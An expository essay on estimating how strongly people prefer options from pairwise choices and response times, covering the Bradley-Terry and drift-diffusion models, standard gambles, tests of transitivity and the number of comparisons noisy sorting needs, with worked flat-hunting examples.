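# Inferring how strongly people prefer things from their choices and response times

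## What a choice shows and what it leaves out

Preference inference is the task of working out what people want, and how strongly, from what they do. The simplest data for this are pairwise choices, in which a researcher offers two options and records which one a person takes. The choice shows which option the person preferred but not by how much. Someone who picks tea over coffee may only slightly prefer tea or may find coffee undrinkable. Researchers can also record how long the person took to answer, with almost no extra effort. People tend to answer quickly when they like one option much better and slowly when the two are close, so response times may carry some of the information about strength that the choice alone lacks.

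Economists want to know how strong people's preferences are when they estimate quantities such as how steeply people discount future money. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) estimated larger discount factors and made better predictions when they added response times to the choice data from the same experiment. Psychologists use choices and response times together to tell a weak preference from a cautious temperament. Response times appeal to designers of recommender systems because choices are often uninformative. A customer may reject every product on a page, but Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference* that the seller can still learn from the items she lingered over. People who train AI systems on human judgements face the same problem with the many pairwise verdicts they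 collect to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs according to human preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes response times as a signal of how strong the preference behind each verdict is. A related field, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward an agent pursues from the sequence of actions it takes.

### An order without distances

Suppose someone looking for a flat prefers both flat A and flat B to flat C. We would like to know how A compares with B. We would also like to advise her on whether to accept an offer from B's landlord. If she turns it down, she has some chance of getting A, but otherwise she will have to live in C.

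A utility is a number we assign to an option so that preferred options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds that options get equal numbers if the person is indifferent between them. Her two answers mean that A and B both have a higher utility than C, but they don't show how A compares with B.

Now let her tell us that she also prefers A to B. We have the full order, and this is all that ordinal information can give: which option comes above which. The utilities 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit her answers, and so do 1.25, 1 and 0. For the gamble the difference between these two scales is decisive. Write $p$ for her chance of getting A. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, values a gamble at the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. She should therefore hold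 out for A when

$$p\,u_A + (1-p)\,u_C > u_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{u_B - u_C}{u_A - u_C}.$$

If she values the three options at 3, 1 and 0, she should give up the middle one for a gamble between the best and the worst whenever the chance of getting the best is above one in three. If she values them at 1.25, 1 and 0, that chance must be above four in five. At even odds, then, she should gamble in the first case and keep the middle option in the second, even though she ranks the options the same way in both.

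The gamble requires cardinal information, which gives the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The formula depends only on these relative sizes, so adding 10 to every utility or doubling them all leaves the threshold unchanged. Below, we use "preference strength" to mean the size of the utility difference between two options.

A person may like A much more than B and still hate taking risks, so the utilities that explain her gambles need not match the strengths of her preferences among certain outcomes. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* sets out the extra conditions under which a single scale serves for both. These conditions do not always hold. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study of 253 farmers facing price risk, measured risk attitude and strength of preference separately in consecutive years and found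 them to be distinct. A scale of strengths recovered from choices among flats is therefore a reasonable guide to the gamble only if we assume those conditions.

### Why people answer the same question differently

In the laboratory, people do not always choose the same item from the same pair, even a few minutes apart, and the time they take also varies (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki 2015, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*). *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer 2018) lists the usual explanations: a person may perceive the options imperfectly, her tastes may fluctuate, or the data may mix people who want different things.

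This inconsistency is a nuisance for anyone who wants only the order. For anyone who wants strengths it is useful, because people reverse themselves more often when two options are close. The Bradley-Terry model turns that regularity into a formula. The probability of choosing A over B is a logistic function of their utility difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

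A difference of 0.2 gives a probability of 55%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). Statisticians have since found many other justifications for it, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) sorts into six types. The Elo ratings in chess derive from it, and *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) extends it to score items from users' comparisons on Tournesol, a video recommendation platform.

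We can run the formula backwards to get the utility difference, which is the logarithm of the odds. If our flat-hunter picks A over C in 95% of repetitions and B over C in 73%, then A lies 2.94 above C and B lies 0.99 above C. These choices alone imply that A lies 1.95 above B, so she would pick A over B about 88% of the time, even though she has never compared the two. They also imply that she should choose a gamble between A and C over getting B for certain if the chance of A is better than about 34%.

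It also comes from the logistic curve, which is an assumption. Suppose the utility difference between A and B that she acts on is +1 on six occasions out of ten and −2 on the other four. The average is −0.2, so B is the better flat for her, but she picks A 60% of the time. An analyst who fitted the Bradley-Terry model would put A ahead by 0.41. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that the problem is general. Without some assumption about the shape of the noise, an analyst can infer nothing about preferences from choice frequencies, and nobody can check the assumption directly because utility can't be observed.

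### The drift-diffusion model

To bring in response times we need an account of what happens between seeing the options and answering. The most widely used one is the drift-diffusion model, or DDM. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares it to a tug-of-war. The person collects noisy scraps of evidence for one option or the other and keeps a running total of the net balance, and she chooses when the total has moved far enough to one side. In symbols, the evidence at time $t$ is

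$$X(t) = v\,t + B(t),$$

where $v$ is the drift, the average speed and direction in which evidence accumulates, and $B(t)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $t$. She chooses A as soon as $X(t)$ reaches a barrier at $+b$, and B as soon as it reaches $-b$. The barrier is the amount of evidence she requires before choosing. For choices that express preferences, researchers usually make the drift proportional to the utility difference, and since the unit of utility is ours to pick we can set $v = u_A - u_B$.

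Without noise, the evidence would rise in a straight line and reach the barrier at time $b/v$, so doubling the preference strength would halve the time. With noise, the time varies from choice to choice, but it is still shorter on average when the preference is stronger. When the drift is close to zero, the evidence moves back and forth until noise happens to push it to one of the barriers, which takes longer on average and ends at the wrong barrier nearly half the time.

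The model also contains the Bradley-Terry formula. Echenique and colleagues show that an analyst who throws the response times away is left with a logistic choice curve in which the utility difference is multiplied by $2b$. Setting $b = 1/2$ gives exactly the formula above. They show as well that if we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals $v/b$. The average choice is $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the probability of choosing A, so the average decision time is $b(2P-1)/v$. With $b = 1/2$ this works out as follows, in the model's own units of time:

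| Utility difference | Probability of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.249 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.099 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.071 |

On an easy question, where the utility difference between the options is large, increasing that difference from 5 to 7 hardly changes the choices. Reversals fall from about seven in a thousand to about one, but the average decision time falls by 28%. On a hard question, where the difference is small, increasing it from 0.2 to 1 changes the choices a good deal and the average time very little.

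This gives another way to compare the flats. If she picks A over C quickly and B over C slowly, A is probably further above C than B is, so she probably prefers A to B. We couldn't infer that from the choices alone, because they show only that she prefers both A and B to C. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work by Krajbich and co-authors, and they prove a version of it for noisy choices, assuming the noise is symmetric.

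Researchers had linked ease to speed before the model existed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1937 study of favourite colours and a 1967 study in which people were slower to tell which of two numbers was larger when the numbers were close. They also note the oddity that people spend the most time on the decisions where they have the least to lose. They explain that a person does not know in advance that two options are nearly equal and needs time to find out.

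A slow answer can have causes other than a weak preference. Konovalov and Krajbich imagine Anne and Bob, who both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks, Anne after 5 seconds and Bob after 10. Anne is probably more patient, but she may instead be following a rule of thumb while Bob deliberates, or she may simply be younger. Bob may also be more cautious, which the DDM represents as a higher barrier. For a utility difference of 1, doubling the barrier from 1/2 to 1 more than triples the average decision time, from 0.231 to 0.762, and raises the probability of choosing the better option from 73% to 88%. Looking at choices and times together helps because cautious people and people with weak preferences are both slow, but cautious people choose more consistently.

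Bob may also just read slowly. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, divide a response time into the time for taking in the options, the time for deciding, and the time for producing the response. Evidence accumulates only during the decision time, and they call the rest non-decision time. Suppose two decisions take 0.3 and 0.6 seconds and non-decision time adds 0.4 seconds to each. The observed times are then 0.7 and 1.0 seconds, so their ratio is about 1.4 instead of 2. An analyst who forgets to subtract the 0.4 seconds will think the two preferences are closer in strength than they are. Ratcliff and McKoon report that non-decision time usually varies much less than decision time, so in a laboratory task it is roughly constant. I would not expect that to hold for questions with a page of text to read, where an analyst could easily mistake reading time for hesitation.

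The simple DDM with fixed barriers implies that, for any one pair of options, a person takes equally long on average whichever option she chooses. In many experiments, however, the less common choice tends to take longer. Fudenberg and colleagues add that the model predicts times that are too long when the utility difference is small. They attribute these faults to the assumption that the person knows how large the utility difference is and is unsure only of its direction, which is the case in which fixed barriers are optimal. If she is also learning its size, then a long period in which the evidence favors neither option suggests that the two are about equally good, so she should settle for less evidence as time passes. Their version of the model therefore has barriers that shrink towards zero.

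Ratcliff and McKoon would apply the model only to single-stage decisions with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Anne and Bob take much longer than that, as does anyone comparing two essays. For slow, considered judgements, it seems safer to rely on the general tendency of strong preferences to produce faster answers than on the exact equation.

### Identification and sample complexity

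One reason an analyst may fail to learn a quantity is that she has the wrong kind of data. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. If the flat-hunter never contradicted herself, we could repeat our three questions forever and still not learn whether A is worth the gamble. If we assume nothing about noise, choice frequencies don't even identify the order of A and B, as the example with +1 and −2 shows.

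Response times can change what we can infer from choices. In that example, she picks B only when the momentary difference is large, so if large differences produce quick answers, she will choose B faster than she chooses A. That pattern suggests she may not prefer A, even though she chooses it more often. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when the rarer choice is not much faster than the more common one, in a sense they make precise, the person prefers the option they choose more often, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

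The other obstacle is having too little data of the right kind. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For the pair with a utility difference of 0.2, she picks the better option 55% of the time. After $n$ repetitions, the observed share has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap between 55% and 50% reaches two standard errors only after 400 repetitions. The order of her preferences is identified in principle, but few people would answer that many questions.

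Response times might also help here by making each answer more informative. For a DDM in which utility is a linear function of the options' attributes, Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the estimated drift shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Choices alone can achieve the same rate, but with a multiplier that grows when most of the choices are nearly certain, so the improvement to look for is a smaller multiplier.

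## Deciding what to recover: an order, strengths or a full scale

An order of preference is enough if the flat-hunter only needs somewhere to live, but we also need the sizes of the gaps between flats if she has to decide whether to turn down one landlord in the hope of hearing from another. Consistent choices between flats that she would get for certain reveal only the order, however many flats we show her. To estimate the gaps, we need her choices between gambles, her response times or inconsistencies in her choices.

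### Building a scale from gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that choices between gambles can determine a scale. Their theorem applies to a person who can compare any two gambles and whose preferences are transitive: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. For any flat she ranks between the best and the worst, there must also be a gamble between those two that she likes exactly as much. The fourth condition, independence, requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does after we mix both with the same third outcome in the same proportion. If all four conditions hold, she prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, and her choices determine her utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which we can choose freely, as we do with temperature.

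The procedure that puts this into practice is the standard gamble. Suppose there are ten flats. We split them into five pairs and ask which flat she prefers in each. The best of the ten must be among the five winners and the worst among the five losers, so four more comparisons find the best and another four find the worst, which makes 13. We give the worst flat a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. A gamble with chance $p$ of the best flat and otherwise the worst then has an average utility of $p$, so the utility of any other flat is the $p$ at which she is indifferent between the flat and the gamble. We can find it by halving. For a flat that is worth 0.7 to her, the questions go like this:

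| Chance of the best flat in the gamble | She takes | Utility lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | the flat | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3/4 | the gamble | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 5/8 | the flat | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 11/16 | the flat | 0.688 and 0.75 |
| 23/32 | the gamble | 0.688 and 0.719 |
| 45/64 | the gamble | 0.688 and 0.703 |

Six answers leave an interval 1/64 wide. Eight flats need 48 such questions, and with the first 13 that makes 61.

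We don't need to sort all ten flats first, because the gambles use only the best and the worst. The order of the other eight follows from their utilities unless two of them fall in the same interval. Sorting would narrow the starting range for some of the halvings, but it can take 22 comparisons or more.

The halving cannot correct a mistaken answer. If she takes the gamble by mistake in the first row, the other five questions can raise the estimate only to just under 0.5. If every answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, she would get all 61 right only about 4% of the time. In practice, mistakes should cluster in the last rows, where the flat and the gamble are worth almost the same to her and an error barely changes the estimate. Even so, anyone using this procedure on real people should repeat the early questions.

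Repetition does not help if she violates independence. Suppose she prefers B for certain to an 80% chance of A, with C as the outcome if she loses. If we divide both chances by four, she chooses between a 25% chance of B and a 20% chance of A, again with C otherwise. Many people now switch to A. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the first choice implies that B's utility is above 0.8, and the second implies that it is below 0.8. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and some have suggested that it is only noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, tested this on new experimental data and found a systematic preference that noise can't explain. The standard gamble always compares a certain option with a risky one, so if someone is drawn to certainty, her measured utilities for the middle flats will be too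 high to predict her choices when every option is risky.

### Ranking the gaps

We could leave risk out and ask her which improvement is larger, the one from C to B or the one from B to A. If the utilities of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, the second is larger, and if they are 1.25, 1 and 0, the first is. Her answer therefore distinguishes two scales that no choice between the flats could. To distinguish 3, 1 and 0 from 5, 1 and 0, we would need more flats. If she finds that some flat D lies halfway between A and C, then D has a utility of 1/2 on a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A, and a flat halfway between C and D has a utility of 1/4. With flats that differ finely enough in utility, we could keep halving the intervals and recover a full scale, again up to its zero point and unit.

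Few people have practice in comparing improvements, but response times may rank the gaps without anyone having to ask. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *Response Time and Utility*, work out what follows if the time $t(x,y)$ that a person takes to choose $x$ over $y$ satisfies

$$f(t(x,y)) = u(x) - u(y)$$

for some decreasing function $f$. They assume nothing else about $f$. They prove that if the set of options is rich enough to contain the intermediate flats that halving needs, a few conditions on the choices and times hold exactly when such a utility function exists. It is then unique up to its zero point and unit. So choices between sure things can yield as much as choices between gambles, provided that we have the times and trust the equation.

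With a finite set of options, the scale is no longer unique, but the equation becomes testable. Suppose she ranks four flats in the order A, B, C, D. She takes 2 seconds to choose A over B, 2.5 to choose B over C and 3 to choose C over D. She takes 1.8 seconds for A over C, 1.5 for B over D and 1 for A over D. No utility function fits these times, even though each wider gap gets a quicker answer than the narrower gaps inside it. The gap from A to B must be larger than the gap from C to D, because she answered faster. Adding the gap from B to C to both makes the gap from A to C larger than the gap from B to D, but she took longer to choose A over C than B over D. Echenique and Saito's general test uses similar reasoning. Around a closed loop of options, gains and losses in utility must cancel. The test checks whether every loss can be matched with a separate gain that she chose at least as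 quickly. If it can, and she chose some gain strictly faster than its matching loss, the gains outweigh the losses and the data contradict the equation.

They also consider the opposite case, in which larger differences take longer. A person might know how much is at stake but not which option is better, and might hurry when little depends on the answer. The same conditions then apply with the inequalities reversed, and we can use the data to tell which case we are in. If she takes longer to choose A over C than either A over B or B over C, the assumption that larger differences take less time is wrong for her.

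All of this assumes that she always gives the same answer to the same question and takes the same time to do so. Echenique and Saito acknowledge that real choices and response times are noisy, and offer the deterministic case as a first step.

### What noisy choices identify

A person who contradicts herself gives us frequencies to work with. What we can infer from them depends on how much we assume about the noise, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show in *Time Will Tell* how response times can replace some of these assumptions:

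| Assumption about the noise | Choice frequencies alone | Frequencies and response times |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The order of a pair, if the times meet a condition |
| Symmetric around the true difference | The order of every pair she has compared | Often the order of two options she has compared only with a third |
| Symmetric and of the same shape for every pair | The order of two options she has compared only with a third | The exact probability that she would choose one of those two over the other |
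| Logistic, as in the Bradley-Terry model | All the utility differences | Nothing more, if choices are unlimited |

Their example of asymmetric noise is a choice between a safe payment of 1 and a ticket that pays 20 with a chance of 1 in 20. The person values an amount $m$ at $m^\alpha$, and her attitude to risk varies, with $\alpha$ equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the ticket whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, which is 40% of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that she prefers the safe payment. But she sometimes prefers the ticket much more strongly than she ever prefers the safe payment. The ticket's utility minus that of the safe payment ranges from −0.83 to 2.31 and averages about 0.05, so the ticket is slightly better for her on average.

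To guard against this mistake, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that each answer takes a time that falls as the momentary utility difference grows, whichever option that difference favors. Let $p$ be the probability that she chooses A over B, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of her choices of A and of B that she makes within time $t$. Their theorem states that she prefers A, or is at worst indifferent, if

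$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad\text{for all } t.$$

If the inequality is strict at some $t$, the preference is also strict. Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ shows that, at every $t$, she must have chosen A at least as often as B by then.

To see why this works, write $V$ for the momentary difference in favor of A. She chooses A within time $t$ when $V$ is at least some size $v$, and she chooses B within the same time when $V$ is $-v$ or lower. The average of any such quantity is

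$$E[V] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(V \ge v) - P(V \le -v)\big]\,dv.$$

As $v$ runs through all sizes, $t$ runs through all times, and the bracket equals $p\,F_A(t) - (1-p)\,F_B(t)$. If this expression is never negative, the average can't be negative either, so we don't need to know which time corresponds to which size of difference.

Suppose Carol and Dan each choose between A and B a hundred times. Both choose A 60 times, at the same speeds, but they differ in how quickly they choose B.

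| Answers within | A, Carol and Dan | B, Carol | B, Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| 4 seconds | 48 | 36 | 37 |
| any time | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Carol is a little faster when she chooses B, making a quarter of those choices within a second, compared with a fifth of her choices of A. The condition still holds because A is ahead in every row, so she prefers A, assuming that these counts are her true frequencies and that A stays ahead between the rows. Dan's quickest answers favor B, so the condition fails for him, and his data are consistent with either option being better for him on average. We can suppose for simplicity that all his slower answers come from a utility difference of 1. Then A is better by 0.16 on average if his answers within a second come from a difference of 2, but B is better by 0.16 if they come from a difference of 10.

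The failure does not show that Dan prefers B. The condition in the last row requires the person to choose A at least half the time, so it can confirm a preference for the more common choice or leave the question open, but it can never show a preference for the less common one. It also leaves the question open in the lottery ticket example. Every choice with a difference above 0.83 is for the ticket, and these choices are the fastest and make up about a fifth of the total. The condition therefore fails for the safe payment, and the analyst avoids wrongly concluding that the person prefers it but still doesn't learn which option the person does prefer.

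Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this cautious criterion always finds the right order if the noise is symmetric, or if the choices come from a DDM with fixed or shrinking barriers. Random delays that are independent of the preference don't affect the result if the noise is symmetric and can produce differences of any size. With a hundred answers the criterion is less reliable, since Carol's first row is based on 12 choices against 10.

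The theorem still assumes that a preference for A and an equally strong preference for B produce equally fast choices. A person who keeps a finger on the key for B would break this assumption by choosing B faster at every strength of preference. The theorem also defines a preference as an average, so someone who slightly favors A on most days and strongly favors B on the rest may count as preferring B. Data from a single pair can't test any of this, because every possible pattern of choices and times for two options fits some combination of noise and speed.

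If we assume the noise is symmetric, we can make the earlier comparison of A and B through C precise. Suppose she chooses A over C 80 times in a hundred and B over C 60 times. For the first pair, we take the response time of her 20th-fastest choice of A, because she chooses C 20 times. For the second, we take the response time of her 40th-fastest choice of B, because she chooses C 40 times. Because the noise is symmetric, the momentary difference exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero, so each of these times corresponds to a difference of twice the average for its pair. A shorter time means a larger difference, so if the times are 1.1 and 2.4 seconds, A lies further above C than B does. Comparing mean response times has no such justification.

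If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, we can predict how often she would choose A over B. We first find the time by which she has chosen B in half of all her answers to "B or C?" The predicted probability is the share of all her answers to "A or C?" in which she chose A within that time. Earlier, we used the Bradley-Terry model to predict from frequencies of 95% and 73% against C that she would choose A over B about 88% of the time. If this method gives 76% instead, the logistic curve is the wrong shape for her, and we can check by asking her to choose between A and B.

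These results concern orders and probabilities. *Time is Knowledge* (2024), a successor to *Time Will Tell*, goes further and shows in general which properties of an unobserved quantity can be detected from response times. One of its applications tests whether an extra unit of income adds less happiness when income is higher, which is a question about the size of differences in happiness.

### When choices go round in a circle

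So far we have assumed that the person has a utility function. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she has none, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. But her choices can form a cycle even when her preferences don't. Suppose she is indifferent between three flats and picks at random when made to choose between each pair. Two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look intransitive by chance.

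Shifting preferences can also produce a cycle, and repeating the choices won't remove it, however many times they are repeated. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic adviser who chooses between meeting places A, B and C, always taking the one nearer to where she has just taught. Her ranking is transitive on each day: A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Across the three days, though, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

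Suppose each step down a ranking adds a minute to her walk. Then A beats B by one minute on two days and loses by two minutes on the third, and the same holds for the other pairs. Averaged over the week, the three places are equally good. If she chooses faster when the difference is larger, her fastest choice in every pair will be the less common one. The condition in *Time Will Tell* then fails for all three pairs, and an analyst would have no grounds for calling her preferences cyclical.

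Mixtures of transitive rankings can't produce just any frequencies. Regenwetter and colleagues use the fact that for any three options

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1.$$

A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices rank A above B above C, but he violates the inequality, which requires at least 80% for the last pair. Counting majority cycles can therefore wrongly flag the first adviser as intransitive and miss the second adviser's violation. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the stricter test to 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants, 12 fell outside the permitted range, only four of them significantly at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance would produce. They concluded that the evidence for intransitive preferences was much weaker than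 psychologists had believed.

That conclusion seems to me stronger than the test supports. The first adviser's frequencies would look the same if she really had cyclical preferences and made a mistake a third of the time, so an analyst can't separate the two explanations using frequencies alone. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, separate them using response times. The condition for a revealed preference applies to one pair at a time, so it does not require the person to have a single utility function. If it shows a strict preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, no transitive preferences with noise could have produced the data, given the assumed link between difference and speed. Alós-Ferrer et al. found that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations in two data sets were genuine in this sense.

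An analyst can still fit a utility function to someone whose preferences really do form a cycle. If she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, every option wins half of its comparisons, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same utility. It then predicts a 50% split in every pair, when the actual split is 67% to 33%. The analyst could instead reverse one of her three preferences to get an order, but would have to decide which one to overrule. With many options, even finding the order that overrules the fewest choices is computationally hard. I would rather report the tie, or show her the cycle and ask her about it. If the cycle only involves flats she would never take, the analyst can leave it unresolved.

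### Choosing a target

If she only wants the best of the ten flats, nine comparisons will find it, and she doesn't need to rank the others. If flats may be taken before she can sign for them, she needs the full order to know which to try next. To predict her choices, it is enough to know the differences in value between flats, measured in units of her own noise, and choice frequencies supply these if the Bradley-Terry model is right. These differences are also the natural thing to estimate when we want to know how strongly she feels about flats she can have for certain. When she must choose between a flat she can have for certain and a chance of a better one, the standard gamble measures the relevant quantity more directly.

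Some uses require more than any of these scales provides. Averaging utilities across people makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for each person. In tasks with a sequence of actions, different rewards can explain the same behavior.

A full scale is worth asking 61 questions when we will use it for many decisions. If the flat-hunter only has to choose between one offer and a 60% chance of something better, we can ask her directly whether she would take that gamble.

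## How many pairwise choices an ordering takes

If a flat-hunter never contradicts herself, we can work out her ordering of ten flats by asking about roughly half of the 45 pairs, and her ordering of 100 flats by asking about roughly a ninth of the 4,950 pairs. But people make mistakes, mostly between options they like almost equally, so the number of questions needed depends heavily on how many flats are nearly tied and on whether we can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

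### Counting the possible orders

Ten flats can stand in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose for now that she never makes a mistake. Each answer rules out the orders that disagree with it. If we are unlucky, the larger part remains, so one answer can at best halve the number of orders. To get from $n!$ orders down to one with $k$ answers, we need

$$2^k \ge n!, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k \ge \log_2(n!).$$

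For ten flats, $\log_2(10!)$ is about 21.8, so no method can guarantee the right order with fewer than 22 answers. For 100 flats the minimum is 525. In information theory terms, an answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, and specifying an order of $n$ flats takes $\log_2(n!)$ bits.

Merge sort, a standard sorting method, comes close to this minimum. We split the ten flats into two groups of five, order each group and then merge them. To merge, we compare the best remaining flat in each group, move the winner to a joint list, and repeat. Each question places one flat and the last flat needs no question, so merging two groups of five takes at most nine questions. We order each group of five in the same way, by splitting it into a pair and a trio. Ordering the pair takes one question, ordering the trio at most three and merging them at most four, which makes at most eight. The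 total is at most 8 + 8 + 9 = 25. For 100 flats, merge sort takes at most 573 questions, 9% above the minimum. Merge sort saves questions because preferences are transitive, so if the best flat in one group beats the best in the other, it also beats the other group's remaining four.

A researcher who must print the questionnaire in advance can't save questions this way. No flat lies between the ones a respondent ranks fourth and fifth, so we can't infer which of the two she prefers from her other answers. The questionnaire must include that pair. Ten flats have nine such neighbouring pairs, and the researcher doesn't know beforehand which they are. If we draw 22 of the 45 pairs at random, the chance of including all nine is about 1 in 1,800. With 42 pairs, it is one in two. For 100 flats, we would need 4,916 of the 4,950 pairs to have an even chance of including every neighbouring pair.

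### Answers with a fixed error rate

Now let each answer be wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others and whichever two flats we ask about. The information in one answer falls from one bit to

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If a fraction $p$ of answers are wrong, the information in each answer, in bits, is 1 minus the binary entropy of $p$, which measures how uncertain we are whether a given answer is a mistake. An answer carries 0.53 bits if 10% of answers are wrong, 0.12 bits if 30% are, and none if 50% are. For 100 flats, dividing $\log_2(n!)$ by these figures gives a rough minimum of 990 answers if 10% are wrong and 4,420 if 30% are.

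We could try to reach that minimum by running merge sort and asking each question several times, taking the majority answer. With more flats there are more comparisons to get wrong, so each one has to be more reliable, and the number of repeats must grow in proportion to $\log n$. The total is then of order $n(\log n)^2$. Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal showed in 1994 that a better method needs only a multiple of $n\log n$, but they left the multiple open. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, settled it. They proved that, for large $n$, the number of answers both necessary and sufficient for a correct order with probability close to 1 is

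$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n\log_2 n.$$

The bracket is the multiple. A year earlier, Wang, Ghaddar and Wang had only been able to confine it to a wide range:

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Lower bound, 2022 | Upper bound, 2022 | Exact multiple, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.88 | 6.21 | 2.28 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.42 | 32.5 | 10.47 |

For 100 flats, the formula gives about 1,500 answers at a 10% error rate and about 7,000 at 30%. Since the proof is for large $n$, these figures are only a guide.

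The term $1/I(p)$ accounts for the questions needed to find roughly where each flat belongs, and the other term accounts for those needed to confirm the order of neighbours. Checking even a correct list means confirming that each flat beats the one below it, and with $n-1$ checks, each must fail less than about one time in $n$. The efficient way to check a pair is to repeat the question until one flat leads by a fixed number of answers. This is the drift-diffusion model again, with the analyst accumulating the evidence and each answer moving the total one step. The lead grows by $1-2p$ per question on average, and a lead of $k$ gives odds of $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ to 1 that the leading flat is better. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 requires a lead of three at a 10% error rate, which takes at most 3.75 questions on average, and a lead of six at 30%, which takes at most 15.

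Gu and Xu's algorithm separates finding a flat's rough position from checking it carefully. It sorts a small random sample of the flats to use as markers, then uses few comparisons to find which two markers each remaining flat falls between. It then carefully compares flats that fall between the same two markers. An algorithm that inserts each flat into a growing list has to carefully check every new flat against both the one above and the one below.

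If we have to fix all the questions in advance, we can order $n$ items by asking about every pair often enough to get a reliable majority. This takes on the order of $n^2\log n$ answers, which *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) gives as a natural upper bound.

These methods all rely on independent answers to repeated questions. That is reasonable if we ask a new person each time, but a single flat-hunter may remember her earlier choice and repeat it, even if it was a mistake. Swapping two neighbours in the true order changes the correct answer only for that pair, so if she always gets that pair wrong, her other answers cannot reveal the mistake. Gu and Xu note that the full order therefore cannot be recovered reliably when errors persist. They also cite a result that, for error rates below 1/16, an algorithm can with high probability put every option within order $\log n$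 places of its true position. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) presents a newer algorithm for persistent errors.

### What a near-tie costs

A fixed error rate is convenient for proofs, but in the Bradley-Terry model the error rate depends on the utility difference. If the better flat wins with probability $\frac12 + \Delta$, then its share of $r$ answers has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt r)$. For a majority vote to be wrong at most 5% of the time, the margin $\Delta$ must be about 1.64 standard errors, which requires

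$$r \approx \frac{0.68}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{10.8}{(u_A-u_B)^2}.$$

The last step works because $\Delta$ is about a quarter of the utility difference when the difference is small. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of questions. In the earlier example of a pair at 55%, we needed 400 repeats because we asked for two standard errors. If we accept a 5% risk of error instead, we need about 270.

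Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, explain the squared margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that a majority vote is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\Delta^2}$. The guarantee is safe but costs more than twice as many questions as the vote really needs. Stopping as soon as one option has a large enough lead, on the other hand, roughly halves the average number:

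| Better option wins | Utility difference | Majority vote | Hoeffding guarantee | Lead at which to stop | Average answers when stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | about 270 | 600 | 15 | 136 |
| 60% | 0.41 | about 65 | 150 | 8 | 37 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 9 | 24 | 3 | 6 |

To choose the lead, we need to know how close the pair is, which is what we are trying to find out. A lead of three is plenty if the better flat is chosen 75% of the time, but at 55% we would pick the worse flat about a third of the time. An analyst who doesn't know the margin has to require more evidence the longer the choices stay nearly even.

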